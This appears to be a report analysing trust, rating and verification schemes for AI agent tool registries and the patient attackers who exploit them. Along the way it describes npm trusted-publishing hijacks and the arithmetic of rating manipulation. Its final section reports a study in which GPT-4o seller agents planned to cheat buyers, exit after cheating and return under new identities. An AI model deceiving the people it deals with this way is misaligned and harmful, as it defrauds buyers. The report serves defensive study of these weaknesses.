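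Reputation can never fall below zero, and a rater whose rating adds to the system's error loses at least that much reputation. Over time, the error a rater adds can therefore exceed the error they remove by no more than their starting reputation. If new raters start at 0.0001, a thousand fake ones can together add a net error of at most 0.1, which is less than the error from one completely wrong estimate.

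A low starting reputation also delays honest raters, but the delay grows slowly as the starting value falls. If the old estimate is always 0.5 and the rater is always right, reputation grows by a quarter with each rating. A rater who starts at 0.01 reaches full influence after 21 ratings, and one who starts at 0.0001 needs 42. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, later proposed another protocol with a similar aim. It lets honest users deal with one another reliably and limits the damage that each malicious or incompetent user can do.

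The influence limiter suits film recommendations better than software security. It counts each wrong estimate as an error of at most 1, whether the user watched a bad film or lost the keys to a company's cloud account. A rater could gain influence by accurately rating calculators and weather tools, then use it to promote a tool that steals passwords. Outcome reports may also come in before a patient attacker strikes, in which case a rater who praised the attacker's tool is scored as correct and gains influence.

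### Raters who only pretend to be honest

Attackers use camouflage when they rate honestly at first and lie later. *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2016) analyses mathematically how much harm this does. In its model, advisors observe whether something is good or bad and then report to a user, who initially considers both equally likely. Honest advisors always tell the truth, while attackers can mix truth and lies in any pattern. An attack is more harmful the less information the reports give the user. A report that the user can fully rely on provides one bit of information, and a useless report provides none.

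The harm depends on whether users can later find out if a report was true. Suppose an advisor who is equally likely to be honest or an attacker makes five reports. If the user always learns the truth afterwards, camouflage leaves 4 of the 5 bits of information, no matter when the attacker switches from truth to lies. Lying from the start also leaves 4 bits. A consistent liar is still informative because a user who has caught one lie can assume the opposite of whatever the advisor reports next.

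Unpredictable attackers do much more harm. Under formulas derived by Wang and colleagues, the most harmful strategy leaves only about 1.5 of the 5 bits. An attacker using it has about a 48% chance of telling the truth in the first report, then keeps mixing truth and lies so that neither becomes predictable.

Camouflage is even less useful against users who never find out which reports were true. They cannot reward honesty, so a truthful report only gives them information. Against all the users in the model, the most harmful attackers never start by telling the truth more than half the time. Attackers can make the reports worthless to a user with any ability to check them only if they greatly outnumber honest advisors. For five reports, at most one advisor in 32 can be honest.

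This is reassuring about camouflage in general, but the model gives every report equal weight. An attacker might be willing to provide four accurate reports on trivial tools to make one lie about a tool that handles passwords believable. Wang and colleagues also limit their analysis to advisors and exclude sellers who behave well before cheating, so their result does not apply to publishers who do the same.

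### What happened when anyone could rate an agent

The ERC-8004 standard for rating AI agents went live in January 2026. It runs on blockchains, public ledgers that no single operator needs to control. Anyone can register an agent, and any account can rate it except those of its owner and authorised operators. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records. These ratings are of agents rather than tools, but an open tool registry would face much the same problem with fake identities.

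The registry's raw average met none of the four conditions that Xiong and colleagues set for a usable score: ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, nobody must be able to move the score at will with a few hostile ratings, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it earns.

It failed to keep ratings on a common scale because reviewers can enter almost any number and label it as they wish. Some used 0 to 5, others used 0 to 100, and 730 entries on Base recorded revenue. On Ethereum, even ratings with the same label, "review", mixed two scales, with a median of 4 and a quarter of the values at 86 or higher.

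The lack of limits also means that one rating can move an average anywhere. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single entry of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Capping the values at a maximum v<sub>max</sub> prevents this trick, but the attacker can still submit several top ratings. To raise an average of n ratings from m to a target τ, they need

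k = ⌈n(τ − m) / (v<sub>max</sub> − τ)⌉

fake ratings, where the brackets mean rounding up. If an agent has 10 ratings averaging 85, the target is 90 and the maximum is 100, then k = 10 × 5 / 10 = 5. The original ratings total 850 and the fake ones add 500, and 1,350 divided by 15 is exactly 90. An agent with 1,000 ratings at the same average would need 500 fake ones. At the median price of $0.0027 per rating on Base, those would cost $1.35.

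Most agents had so few ratings that the median agent needed only one fake rating to reach 90. The table gives the main results for each blockchain.

| Finding | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
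| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source as possible Sybil identities. This evidence is circumstantial, since a company might fund accounts for many real customers. But the largest groups reused the same scores and labels across agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

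Among agents with both flagged and unflagged reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median agent's average by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BSC. The study does not show that anyone lost money as a result. The sums at stake were also small. On Base, the median was $0.70 per agent among payments the researchers could attribute, though this was still 259 times the cost of manipulating a score.

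In fairness to ERC-8004's designers, they never offered the raw average as a trust signal. They warn in the specification that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to Sybil identities, and its summary function requires the caller to name the reviewers whose ratings should count. They expected other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues accept this but say that the expected system for rating reviewers does not yet exist. This is a serious gap because choosing the reviewers is the hard part of the problem.

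They recommend fixed scales, medians instead of averages, proof of payment or of a completed task, and limits on the influence of accounts funded from the same source. A median would stop one extreme rating from dominating, but an attacker could still control it by supplying more than half the ratings, such as 11 fake ones against 10 honest ones. They also recommend making influence more expensive as the stakes rise, perhaps with a deposit that dishonest reviewers forfeit, which deals more directly with the low price of fake accounts.

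### From a trust score to a payment limit

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies maximum flow to payments between agents. The system, released in October 2026, approves a payment only if paths of trust from the buyer to the seller can carry the full amount. In the paper's example, honest agents have two links to an attacker's group, each with a capacity of 10. Even if the attacker creates links with a capacity of 1,000 among the fake accounts, honest agents have no more than 20 at risk at once.

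AgentValve reserves capacity so that this limit holds when several payments happen at once. A payment of $5 reserves $5 on every link along its route, so another payment cannot rely on the same trust. The buyer then reports on the service. A positive report releases the reserved capacity and adds a direct link of $5 from the buyer to the seller. A neutral report, or no report by the deadline, releases the capacity without adding anything. A complaint permanently removes the reserved capacity.

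To let new sellers join, the system starts with a group of agents assumed to be honest. A newcomer can buy its first link from one of them by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity. An attacker would have to pay this fee for each fake seller, whereas ERC-8004 has no such cost per identity.

Malicious buyers could make false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits the damage by capping the length of each route. With a cap of six links, an attacker can destroy at most $5 of that trust for every $1 they have paid to honest agents. The attack could cost less than this ratio suggests if an honest seller refunds the attacker.

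To test the system, Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They treated parts of it as hostile and added up to 10,000 fake accounts. The amount at risk stayed at the original limit, while two comparison rules based on total positive feedback allowed 10,000 times as much. That result follows from the theorem, and the comparison rules had no defence against fake accounts, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as designed.

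In tests of ordinary payments on a sparse network, 44 of 100 sampled payments were too large for the network to carry by any route. AgentValve approved 50 when it could combine up to eight paths of up to ten links each, but only 13 when it could use a single path of at most two links. In a denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, the looser setting allowed every payment. Protection from fake accounts therefore meant blocking at least half of the sampled payments in the sparse network, and a new tool registry would probably start with a sparse network too. Approving a payment over a single link cost about $0.04 to $0.21.

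### A patient attacker stays within the limit

Flow-based trust limits what an attacker can gain from fabricated support, but not from support the attacker has earned. In the network above, publisher P received 7 units of trust because Ben and Chloe had good experiences with P's tools. Even if those experiences were real and the calculation is correct, P may be a patient attacker whose next update is malicious.

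Under AgentValve, good conduct raises the amount a seller can later steal. Suppose a new seller pays $10 for a first link and then makes 100 honest sales of $10 each to different buyers, who all report that they are satisfied. Each sale adds a $10 link, so the total that honest buyers could lose to this seller rises from $10 to $1,010. The seller has also earned $1,000 from the sales.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the risk at one moment rather than losses over time, and that positive reports increase the limit. They note that if buyers do not recognise a fraud before the reporting deadline, the system restores the capacity and the seller can cheat them again. Slow detection would therefore weaken the protection considerably.

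For agent tools, the payment may also be the smallest part of the buyer's loss. A seller who charged $1 for a tool and used it to copy the buyer's cloud password would need only $1 of capacity.

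## Verification badges, identity checks and signatures

A score calculated from endorsements doesn't show who is behind an account. A registry's operators can check that directly, or inspect the tool itself, and show the result as a badge. But they award similar-looking badges for very different checks, and few of those checks cover what a tool does.

### Four claims behind one tick

Suppose a company named Acme publishes a weather server, and the listing has a green tick. The registry's operators could mean any of four things by it:

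- Identity: the publisher is Acme Ltd, a real company with a known address.
- Control of a name: the publisher controls acme.com, or the GitHub account "acme".
- Origin: the files on offer came from Acme, and nobody has changed them since.
- Examination: someone looked at what the code does.

Only an examination covers the tool's behaviour, and only for the version examined. If a reviewer passes version 1.4 on Monday and Acme releases version 1.5 on Tuesday, Acme still controls its domain, but nobody has examined the code that users now receive. Pautsch and colleagues would therefore attach each record of a check to one version of an agent, so that nobody mistakes it for a check of a later release.

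Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, someone can publish malicious code under their real name, or harmless code while impersonating someone else.

### What current schemes check

| Scheme | What the operators check | Claim it supports | When they check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Control of a GitHub account or web domain | Control of a name | When the publisher next logs in to publish |
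| ClawHub audit | Whether a release's contents fit its stated purpose | Examination | At each release |
| npm trusted publishing | Whether a release comes from an approved repository and workflow | Origin | At each release |
| Chrome "Featured" badge | Technical practice and design, by manual review | Examination, mainly of quality | Updates get the store's ordinary review |
| Chrome "Established Publisher" badge | Identity and a record of following the store's rules | Identity | Google can withdraw the badge after a violation |
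| Android developer verification | Legal identity and ownership of the app's name and signing key | Identity and control of a name | When the developer registers another app |

According to the Model Context Protocol project's documentation, the MCP Registry checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or domain in a server's name. To publish io.github.alice/weather-server, a publisher logs in to GitHub as alice. To use a domain instead, they put a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, then prove that they hold the matching private key. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under its name, because the registry no longer accepts ordinary membership as proof.

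A listing shows that the publisher controlled the name when they published. If the domain later lapses, its next owner can add a new key and pass the same check. The registry's operators promise nothing beyond this check, and Model Context Protocol's *Moderation policy* warns users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

ClawHub's scanner, ClawScan, audits the contents of each release by reviewing its instructions, files, metadata and declared permissions, according to OpenClaw's *Security audits*. It also considers results from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus products. OpenClaw says the main question is whether the skill is coherent, meaning that its name, summary and requested powers match what it contains. A skill that asks for an email password passes more easily if it is an email skill. Publishers can add notes to explain unusual behaviour, which can prevent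 false alarms but also lets dishonest publishers prepare an excuse.

ClawHub's *Security audit* for one listing notes that ClawScan does not run the skill. Even a perfect audit of this kind would pass a patient attacker's early releases, because an email skill that only handles email matches its stated purpose. The audit could catch the attacker only once the malicious update arrives.

Google introduced its two Chrome badges in 2022. In August 2025 it announced that certified Android phones would require apps to come from verified developers, starting in four countries in September 2026. It later planned an exception for experienced users. Google compared the Android scheme to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag search. The advice in Vercel's find-skills to trust official sources such as Microsoft has the same limit, because it doesn't include a check of the particular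 skill.

### How signing and provenance work

A publisher who signs software creates two linked keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one to share. For each release, the publisher's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with the private key. Changing even one byte of the file would change the fingerprint. The user's software recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. A company called a certificate authority checks the publisher's identity and issues a certificate that connects the publisher's name to the key.

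Anyone who steals the private key can sign as the publisher. Package registries have a similar problem with publishing tokens, the long-lived passwords that let automated systems upload new releases. In July 2025 npm made an alternative called trusted publishing generally available. It works like this:

1. The package's maintainer logs in to npm and names the GitHub repository and workflow file that may publish the package. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs to build and release software.
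2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token that lists the repository, its owner and the workflow.
3. npm checks GitHub's signature and compares those details with the maintainer's settings.
4. If they match, npm issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
5. If the repository and package are both public, npm adds a provenance attestation, a signed record of where and how the workflow built the package.

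Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) describes the same method on the Python registry PyPI and explains that an attacker cannot forge the identity token even if they know everything it should contain. The token also specifies which registry it is for, so it does not work at any other.

Provenance helps users detect a release built outside the project's normal process, but it does not help if the attacker can use that process. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the security company CloudSEK linked a group of attacks to a compromised npm package with valid provenance.

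Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* explains how another attacker got the same result. The attacker, who already had write access to several projects' repositories, created a temporary branch (a parallel copy of the code) in each one, added a workflow with the same filename as the real one, and ran it. By default, npm checked the repository and the filename but not the branch, so it accepted the releases and gave them green badges.

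Maintainers can make this harder with staged publishing, in which a workflow submits a release and a maintainer must approve it using two-factor authentication. Since September 2026, they cannot approve it until a malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Maintainer approval is a good defence against outsiders who take over a workflow. But a patient attacker is already the maintainer and can approve their own malicious release, so the scan is the only remaining check.

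Signing is more useful when it connects a file to code that someone has reviewed. Docker (2025) ties every MCP server it builds for its catalogue to one commit, a fixed snapshot of the source code. A reviewer can examine that snapshot, and users can tell whether they have the version the reviewer saw.

### The flaw in npm's trusted publishing

Trusted publishing depends on npm identifying the right repository. In June 2026 the company Bloom Security told GitHub, which owns npm, that npm could accept a stranger's repository as the maintainer's. npm had recorded repositories by name, such as alice/weather, and a name on GitHub can later belong to someone else.

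Suppose Alice authorises the GitHub repository alice/weather to publish her npm package and later renames her account. An attacker can register the name "alice", create a repository called "weather" and add a workflow with the expected filename. GitHub then issues a genuine token for alice/weather, and npm lets the attacker publish a new version of Alice's package without a stolen password or key.

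GitHub gives every repository and owner a permanent number and includes both numbers in the token. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), npm ignored these numbers until a repository had published the package once. The flaw therefore affected maintainers who had set up trusted publishing but not yet used it, if their old repository name was free to claim.

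Zorz (2026) reported in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that Bloom found more than 1,500 such packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. Bloom's researchers carried out the full attack on a package of their own, and the release had a valid provenance attestation naming the attacker's repository. In the example above, a user who checked the attestation would see alice/weather, the address Alice used to own.

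This was a known kind of mistake. In guidance for package registries last updated in May 2025, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation warned that attackers could abuse settings that relied only on changeable names. He recommended that registries look up and store the permanent numbers during setup.

GitHub announced its fix on 2 October 2026, nearly four months after Bloom's report. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it to publish. The first successful release binds the configuration to the repository's permanent identity, according to npm's *Trusted publishers*. An attacker therefore has at most two days to claim an abandoned name. Bloom does not know whether anyone used the flaw in a real attack.

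Few users would have inspected the attestations closely enough to notice. Bloom estimates that AI agents on a developer's machine install close to 350 packages a month, not counting their dependencies. To check them all, the developer would have to read about 12 attestations a day.

### What it costs to pass a check

An attacker can also pay someone else to get through an identity check. In a 2018 paper, Kristián Kozák and colleagues studied four underground sellers of certificates for signing Windows programs. A standard certificate cost a few hundred dollars, and an extended-validation certificate, which requires a stricter check of the applicant, cost a few thousand. At the time, an extended-validation certificate also gave new programs immediate good standing with SmartScreen, the Microsoft filter that warns users about unfamiliar downloads, so buyers who paid the higher price got a reputation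 as well as a signature.

Kozák and colleagues found that by 2017 malware authors were buying certificates from such sellers more often than stealing them or applying for them directly. The prices they reported are now old but give a sense of scale. An attacker who spends $500 on a certificate and reaches 5,000 victims recovers the cost if each victim is worth 10 cents.

Verification and signing also burden honest publishers. Google set a one-time fee of $25 for full Android verification and planned a free account with limited distribution for students and hobbyists. Developers must also give Google their legal name, address and contact details, which can be a serious risk for someone who publishes a privacy tool under a repressive government. A commercial signing certificate typically costs a few hundred dollars a year. A company can easily afford that, but a volunteer who earns nothing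 from a calculator skill may decide not to bother, so a missing badge is weak evidence against a small publisher.

### When a badge separates good publishers from bad

Economists have a standard test for whether a costly badge carries information. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, applies it to agents that advertise their abilities to one another. The title refers to George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market, where "lemons" are cars with hidden faults. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only what a car of average quality is worth. That is too little for owners of good cars, so they leave the market and average quality falls. Mittal argues that agent networks have the same problem, because an unreliable agent can describe itself in the same words as a reliable one at no cost.

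A credential can solve the problem if it is harder for unreliable providers to get. In Mittal's model, g is the gain from being thought reliable, c<sub>H</sub> is what the credential costs a reliable provider, and c is the extra cost to an unreliable one. The credential separates the two groups if and only if

c<sub>H</sub> ≤ g and c<sub>H</sub> + c > g

A credential separates reliable providers from unreliable ones only if it costs reliable providers less than it brings in and unreliable ones more. If it brings in $1,000 (g), a credential that costs reliable providers $100 and unreliable ones $1,500 works. If unreliable providers can get it for $600, both groups will buy it and callers can't use it to tell them apart. If it costs everyone more than $1,000, nobody will buy it.

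Mittal is mainly concerned with agents that overstate their competence, often because they misjudge it. Callers can test competence by setting a task with a known answer, which a poor agent will struggle to complete. But a patient attacker has a working tool, a valid domain and clean code before attacking, so passing the check costs them no more than it costs an honest publisher. That makes c zero, and the two conditions become c<sub>H</sub> ≤ g and c<sub>H</sub> > g, which cannot both be true.

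Raising the price of a verification badge does not keep out attackers who expect to gain more from it than honest publishers do, because they will pay any fee that an honest publisher would accept. Deterring them requires something that affects only dishonest publishers, such as a penalty after an attack.

Mittal suggests that the loss of future business can provide it. If a provider values next month's income at a fraction δ of this month's, and the chance of detection each month is p, the expected loss is roughly

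δ / (1 − δ) × p × g

With δ at 0.9 and p at 0.5, this is 4.5 times the monthly gain g. A good name worth $1,000 a month would put about $4,500 at stake, which is enough to deter someone who could cheat for an extra $1,000 but not a patient attacker who expects to steal $50,000 at once. The formula also assumes that publishers keep the same identity, so reputation gives little protection where a banned publisher can return under a new name.

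Prosecution is a larger penalty, but attackers discount it by the chance that it will happen. Suppose an attack would bring in $50,000 and a conviction would cost the attacker the equivalent of $200,000. If the attacker puts the probability of conviction at 5%, the expected penalty is $10,000, well below the gain. At 30%, it is $60,000, and the attack is no longer worthwhile. An attacker who signs with someone else's identity may face much less risk of conviction, so the price of a false identity can matter more than the severity of the law.

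Most current schemes are no harder for a patient attacker to satisfy than for an honest publisher. The MCP Registry accepts a free GitHub account or a cheap domain, which cost both the same, and npm's trusted publishing is equally easy for both. A skilled attacker can meet the design standards for Chrome's "Featured" badge. The "Established Publisher" badge requires a record of good conduct, but an attacker can earn money from a useful extension while building that record. Google gave badges to extensions that a group known as ShadyPanda later turned malicious.

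ClawHub's audit comes closer to meeting the condition because it repeats the check at each release. An attacker has to get the malicious update past the scanner, which honest publishers never need to do. How hard this is depends on the scanner. Unit 42 found malicious skills on ClawHub after automated screening began, which suggests that it is not yet very hard. Android verification could meet the condition for developers who use their own names and live where a court could and would act against them. It is much weaker against those who can buy or borrow another person's identity.

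### Where identity checks work well

The same condition shows why these schemes are good at stopping impersonation. Microsoft can prove it controls its GitHub organisation by logging in. A stranger would have to break into an owner's account, so the extra cost c is large for the particular lie the check tests.

Identity checks also make it expensive to return after a ban. If each new account needs a false identity that costs $500, replacing 100 banned accounts costs $50,000. Many crude attacks would stop being profitable at that price, but an attacker who plans a single large strike needs only one $500 identity.

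A verified name is also useful after an attack. Registry staff can use it to find the publisher's other tools, including those under different accounts, and suspend them together. Police and victims' lawyers can use it to begin their inquiries. If the attacker stole or rented the identity, the name may lead only to its real owner, but investigators can still ask how the attacker got it and who else used the same seller.

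## What a genuine clean record shows about a publisher

If a registry solved every problem described so far, each download would come from a different user, each rating from a real customer and each badge from a thorough check. A publisher's track record would then be accurate, but how well it predicted the next release would still depend on how likely a dishonest publisher was to have built the same record.

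### What a clean release proves

Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence on the odds that a publisher is malicious:

odds after a clean release = odds before × (chance that a malicious publisher's release is clean / chance that an honest publisher's release is clean)

An honest publisher's release is clean with a probability of about 1. If a malicious publisher would have attacked with probability 0.2, its release would be clean with probability 0.8, so a clean release lowers the odds that the publisher is malicious by a fifth. If the malicious publisher always meant to wait, its release would also be clean with probability 1, and the odds stay the same. A clean release is therefore evidence only against malicious publishers who might have attacked by then.

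A hypothetical registry has 1,000 publishers. 970 are honest, 25 are impatient attackers who strike with probability 0.2 at each release, and 5 are patient attackers who are still waiting. The registry bans anyone who strikes. After n releases, about 25 × 0.8<sup>n</sup> impatient attackers remain.

| Clean releases | Impatient attackers left | Patient attackers left | Malicious share of publishers | Patient share of attackers |
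|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5 | 3.0% | 17% |
| 5 | 8.2 | 5 | 1.3% | 38% |
| 15 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.6% | 85% |
| 30 | 0.03 | 5 | 0.5% | 99% |

After fifteen clean releases, the risk that a publisher is malicious falls from 3% to 0.6%, so a user has good reason to prefer an established publisher to an unknown one. But patient attackers' share of the remaining publishers rises slightly, from 0.50% to 0.51%, because the registry has banned others but not them. The malicious share cannot fall below that level while they wait to attack, however long the record gets.

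The calculation assumes that someone notices every attack. If half of all attacks go unnoticed, an impatient attacker's release looks clean with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8. After 15 releases, about 5.1 impatient attackers would still have clean records, and the malicious share would be 1.0%. This matters for tools with few users, because a clean record may only mean that nobody checked the releases.

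A clean record is also stronger evidence if the publisher could have gained more by attacking earlier. Fifteen releases of a tool with no users are weak evidence, because hardly anyone would bother to attack through it. Suppose three of the five patient attackers plan to strike at 10,000 users and the other two at a million. A publisher who has had 50,000 users for a year without incident cannot be one of the first three. A long record with many users therefore rules out some patient attackers. But nobody knows their plans, and if a registry announced that it would relax its checks at 50,000 users, attackers could plan to strike just after reaching that number.

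### When a strike pays

The number of attackers who wait depends partly on whether waiting is profitable. For an attacker who wants money, a long con pays when

share of users reached before removal × reach × gain per victim > cost of building the record + value of staying honest

An attacker who publishes a malicious update gives up the future income and standing that staying honest would have brought. Suppose a tool has 10,000 users, 30% of them receive the update before the registry removes it, and each victim is worth $5 to the attacker. The attack earns 0.3 × 10,000 × $5 = $15,000. If building the record cost $4,000 and an honest future is worth $2,000, the attack is profitable because it earns more than the combined $6,000. If the tool only has access to less valuable data, so that each victim is worth $1, the attack earns $3,000 and is not profitable.

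However, only someone starting from nothing has to recover both costs. A publisher who already has the record has spent the $4,000 and would give up only the $2,000 that staying honest is worth, so even the $3,000 strike is profitable. A maintainer who began honestly could become an attacker after falling into debt or losing interest in the project. The table above leaves out this possibility because it is based on the assumption that honest publishers stay honest.

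Registries can raise the attacker's costs by requiring a longer record, but the tool usually gains more users in that time. If another month of maintenance costs the attacker $500 and attracts 1,000 users, it adds 0.3 × 1,000 × $5 = $1,500 to the proceeds of a strike, so each extra month makes the attack $1,000 more profitable. The requirement discourages the attacker only if the tool gains fewer than about 333 users a month. It still gives other people more time to notice something odd, and it keeps out attackers who need money soon.

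Some attackers may ignore this sum. A spy who wants to enter one company's network may need only one of the 10,000 users and be willing to spend far more than $15,000 to reach that user. A saboteur may want to cause damage rather than make money. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, remark that if one malicious act could collapse a whole social order, someone would probably do it for fun.

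### Cheating with an earned reputation

Researchers who study online markets have tested how much a seller can make by earning a reputation and then abusing it. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, describe several methods, three of which need no false ratings:

- Reputation lag: a seller cheats many buyers before the first complaint appears.
- Value imbalance: a seller is honest in small sales and cheats in large ones.
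- Exit: a seller who is about to leave the market cheats freely, having no further use for a good name.

A patient attacker can combine all three by publishing honest early releases, which correspond to the small honest sales, and then a malicious update, which corresponds to the large dishonest one. Complaints are delayed because the update takes time to detect, and the attacker does not need the account afterwards.

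Kerr and Cohen call exit extremely difficult to combat and did not simulate it separately. They tested the other two methods in a simulated market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random in half their sales, and a third used the method being tested. Buyers learned 14 days after paying whether the seller had cheated them, and always reported the truth. An honest seller kept 25% of the price as profit, while a cheating seller shipped nothing and kept the full price, so one dishonest sale earned as much as four honest ones at the same price.

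The market ran for 1,000 days under each of five reputation systems. The table shows the average cheat's profit in the second half of each run as a percentage of an honest seller's. A figure above 100% means cheating was more profitable than selling honestly.

| Reputation system | Random cheating | Reputation lag | Value imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen (each buyer's own experience) | 122% | 139% | 146% |
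| Beta (everyone's reports, counted equally) | 63% | 59% | 126% |
| TRAVOS (own experience, then weighted reports) | 58% | 74% | 225% |
| Yu and Singh (own experience, then neighbours' reports) | 82% | 270% | 200% |
| Basic Trunits (trust units held as security for each sale) | 0% | 101% | 35% |

Random cheating was profitable under only one of the five systems, so the other four worked as intended against a crude attacker. Value imbalance was profitable under four. In the reputation-lag test, sellers behaved honestly for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then opened new accounts. This was profitable under three systems, though only barely under Basic Trunits. Sellers who used several methods at once through separate accounts earned 2.9 to 68 times as much as honest sellers, even though they didn't know which system was in use.

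Beta and TRAVOS coped with reputation lag because, after the first round of cheating, buyers had found honest sellers and preferred them to new accounts. Basic Trunits resisted value imbalance because each honest sale raised a seller's trust in proportion to the sale price. A tool registry could use the same rule, so that fifteen clean releases of a calculator would count for very little when its publisher releases a tool that handles passwords.

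Kerr and Cohen did not try to optimise the timing of the attacks, so a careful cheat might do better. But two-thirds of the sellers in their market were dishonest, which probably makes honest ones harder to find than in most real markets. The results show that these systems can fail, but not what rate of fraud to expect.

### Alternating between good and bad conduct

An attacker might also stay in the market and cheat now and then. *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (Salehi-Abari and White, 2010) proves that four kinds of trust model allow this indefinitely. Its "con-man" behaves well until trust reaches a chosen level, cheats once, then rebuilds trust to that level before cheating again.

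One of the four kinds, which includes Beta and TRAVOS, estimates the chance of good behaviour as

trust = (good acts + 1) / (good acts + bad acts + 2)

After three good acts, trust is 4/5, or 0.8. One bad act lowers it to 4/6, about 0.67. Four more good acts bring it to 8/10, which is 0.8 again. The attacker can cheat once for every four good acts for as long as the system runs. If users demand a trust level of 0.95, the attacker needs 19 good acts after each bad one, no matter how many times it has cheated before.

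The formula works well for a publisher who makes careless mistakes at a steady rate, because past mistakes then predict future ones. Fifteen clean releases give 16/17, or 94%. But a patient attacker does not misbehave at a steady rate, so the 94% does not measure the chance that the attacker's next release will be safe.

Salehi-Abari and White also analyse their own model, AER, which makes trust harder to regain after each offence. AER builds on Yu and Singh's model, in which a good act closes a fixed fraction of the gap between current trust and full trust. In AER, each bad act also reduces the benefit of later good acts and increases the penalty for later bad ones. With one set of their starting values, an attacker needs 3 good acts to recover from each offence in Yu and Singh's model. In AER, the attacker needs 4 after the first offence, then 8, 15, 30 and 66 after the next four. The attacker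 can always regain trust, but soon has to behave well for so long that cheating is hardly worthwhile.

The full proofs in Salehi-Abari and White's *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models* show that the model changes its settings only when someone cheats, so its protection begins only after the first offence. With the same starting values, a newcomer needs 16 good acts to reach a trust level of 0.8 under either model, so an attacker who plans to strike once would see no difference between them.

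### A network where alternating hardly helps

Results were more encouraging in research on lookup networks, where computers find files by asking one another for directions. A malicious computer can give false directions, so in *ReDS* (Akavipat, Al-Ameen and colleagues, 2018) each computer scores its neighbours by whether their past directions led to the right place.

In their analysis, one attacker and one honest neighbour compete for the same requests. The attacker misdirects requests when its score is high enough and behaves well to recover when the score falls. How well this works depends on two settings: how quickly scores respond to new results and how strongly the system prefers the neighbour with the higher score.

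When the system strongly preferred high scores, the attacker misdirected at most 7.1% of requests if scores updated slowly, and exactly one request if they updated quickly. In the fast version, the latest result makes up half of the new score, so a single false answer cuts a perfect score from 1 to 0.5. The system then raises each score to the 100th power before choosing, which leaves the attacker with practically no chance of another request. When the preference was weak, the attacker could still misdirect a substantial share of requests.

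The analysis also assumes that the honest neighbour's score stays fixed and that nobody joins or leaves the network. But the network differs from Kerr and Cohen's market mainly in the conditions an attacker faces, and in most of those conditions agent tools are closer to the market than to the network.

| Condition | Lookup network | Simulated market | Agent tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| When others learn of the offence | Almost at once, by comparing several lookups | After 14 days | After a detection lag of unknown length |
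| Gain from one offence | One misdirected request | Four times the profit of an honest sale at the same price | Possibly more than a lifetime of honest publishing |
| Return under a new name | Needs an identifier from a trusted provider | Free | Often cheap |

Akavipat and colleagues treat the fast version as a success because losing one lookup does little harm. But a patient attacker with 10,000 users needs only one successful attack. The researchers also leave open the case of an attacker who answers every request correctly except those for one file, which is closer to an attack through a trusted tool.

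Making scores fall faster would not deter a patient attacker who plans a single large strike. Mittal's proposal relies on the threat of losing future business, which restrains people only in what economists call a repeated game, where they expect to keep dealing with each other.

Mittal also suggests that when a provider changes the model behind an agent, earlier evidence about the agent should expire and callers should test it again. A registry could treat tool updates the same way, so that fifteen clean releases would not count as evidence that the sixteenth is safe. This would prevent false reassurance from a clean record, but the new test would have to catch the attack by itself.

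### Language models as sellers

Language models can also generate the strategies that Kerr and Cohen programmed by hand. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played every seller and buyer. Sellers chose whether to make high-quality or low-quality products and how to describe them. Buyers saw the description, the price and the seller's past ratings, and learned the true quality only after paying. New ratings became visible after a delay.

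The platform set the prices so that sellers could earn more by cheating. An honest sale earned the seller $4 for a high-quality product and $1 for a low-quality one. Selling a low-quality product as high-quality earned $6 and left the buyer $4 worse off. The researchers did not tell the sellers to exploit the rating system, but asked the sellers about their plans before they acted. The table shows how often the answers revealed an intention to exploit each weakness, averaged over five runs.

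| Weakness | Rate of planned exploitation |
|---|---|
| Exit: cheat before leaving the market | 100% |
| Re-entry: return under a new identity | 63.4% |
| Initial window: cheat before ratings accumulate | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance: save cheating for large sales | 23.2% |
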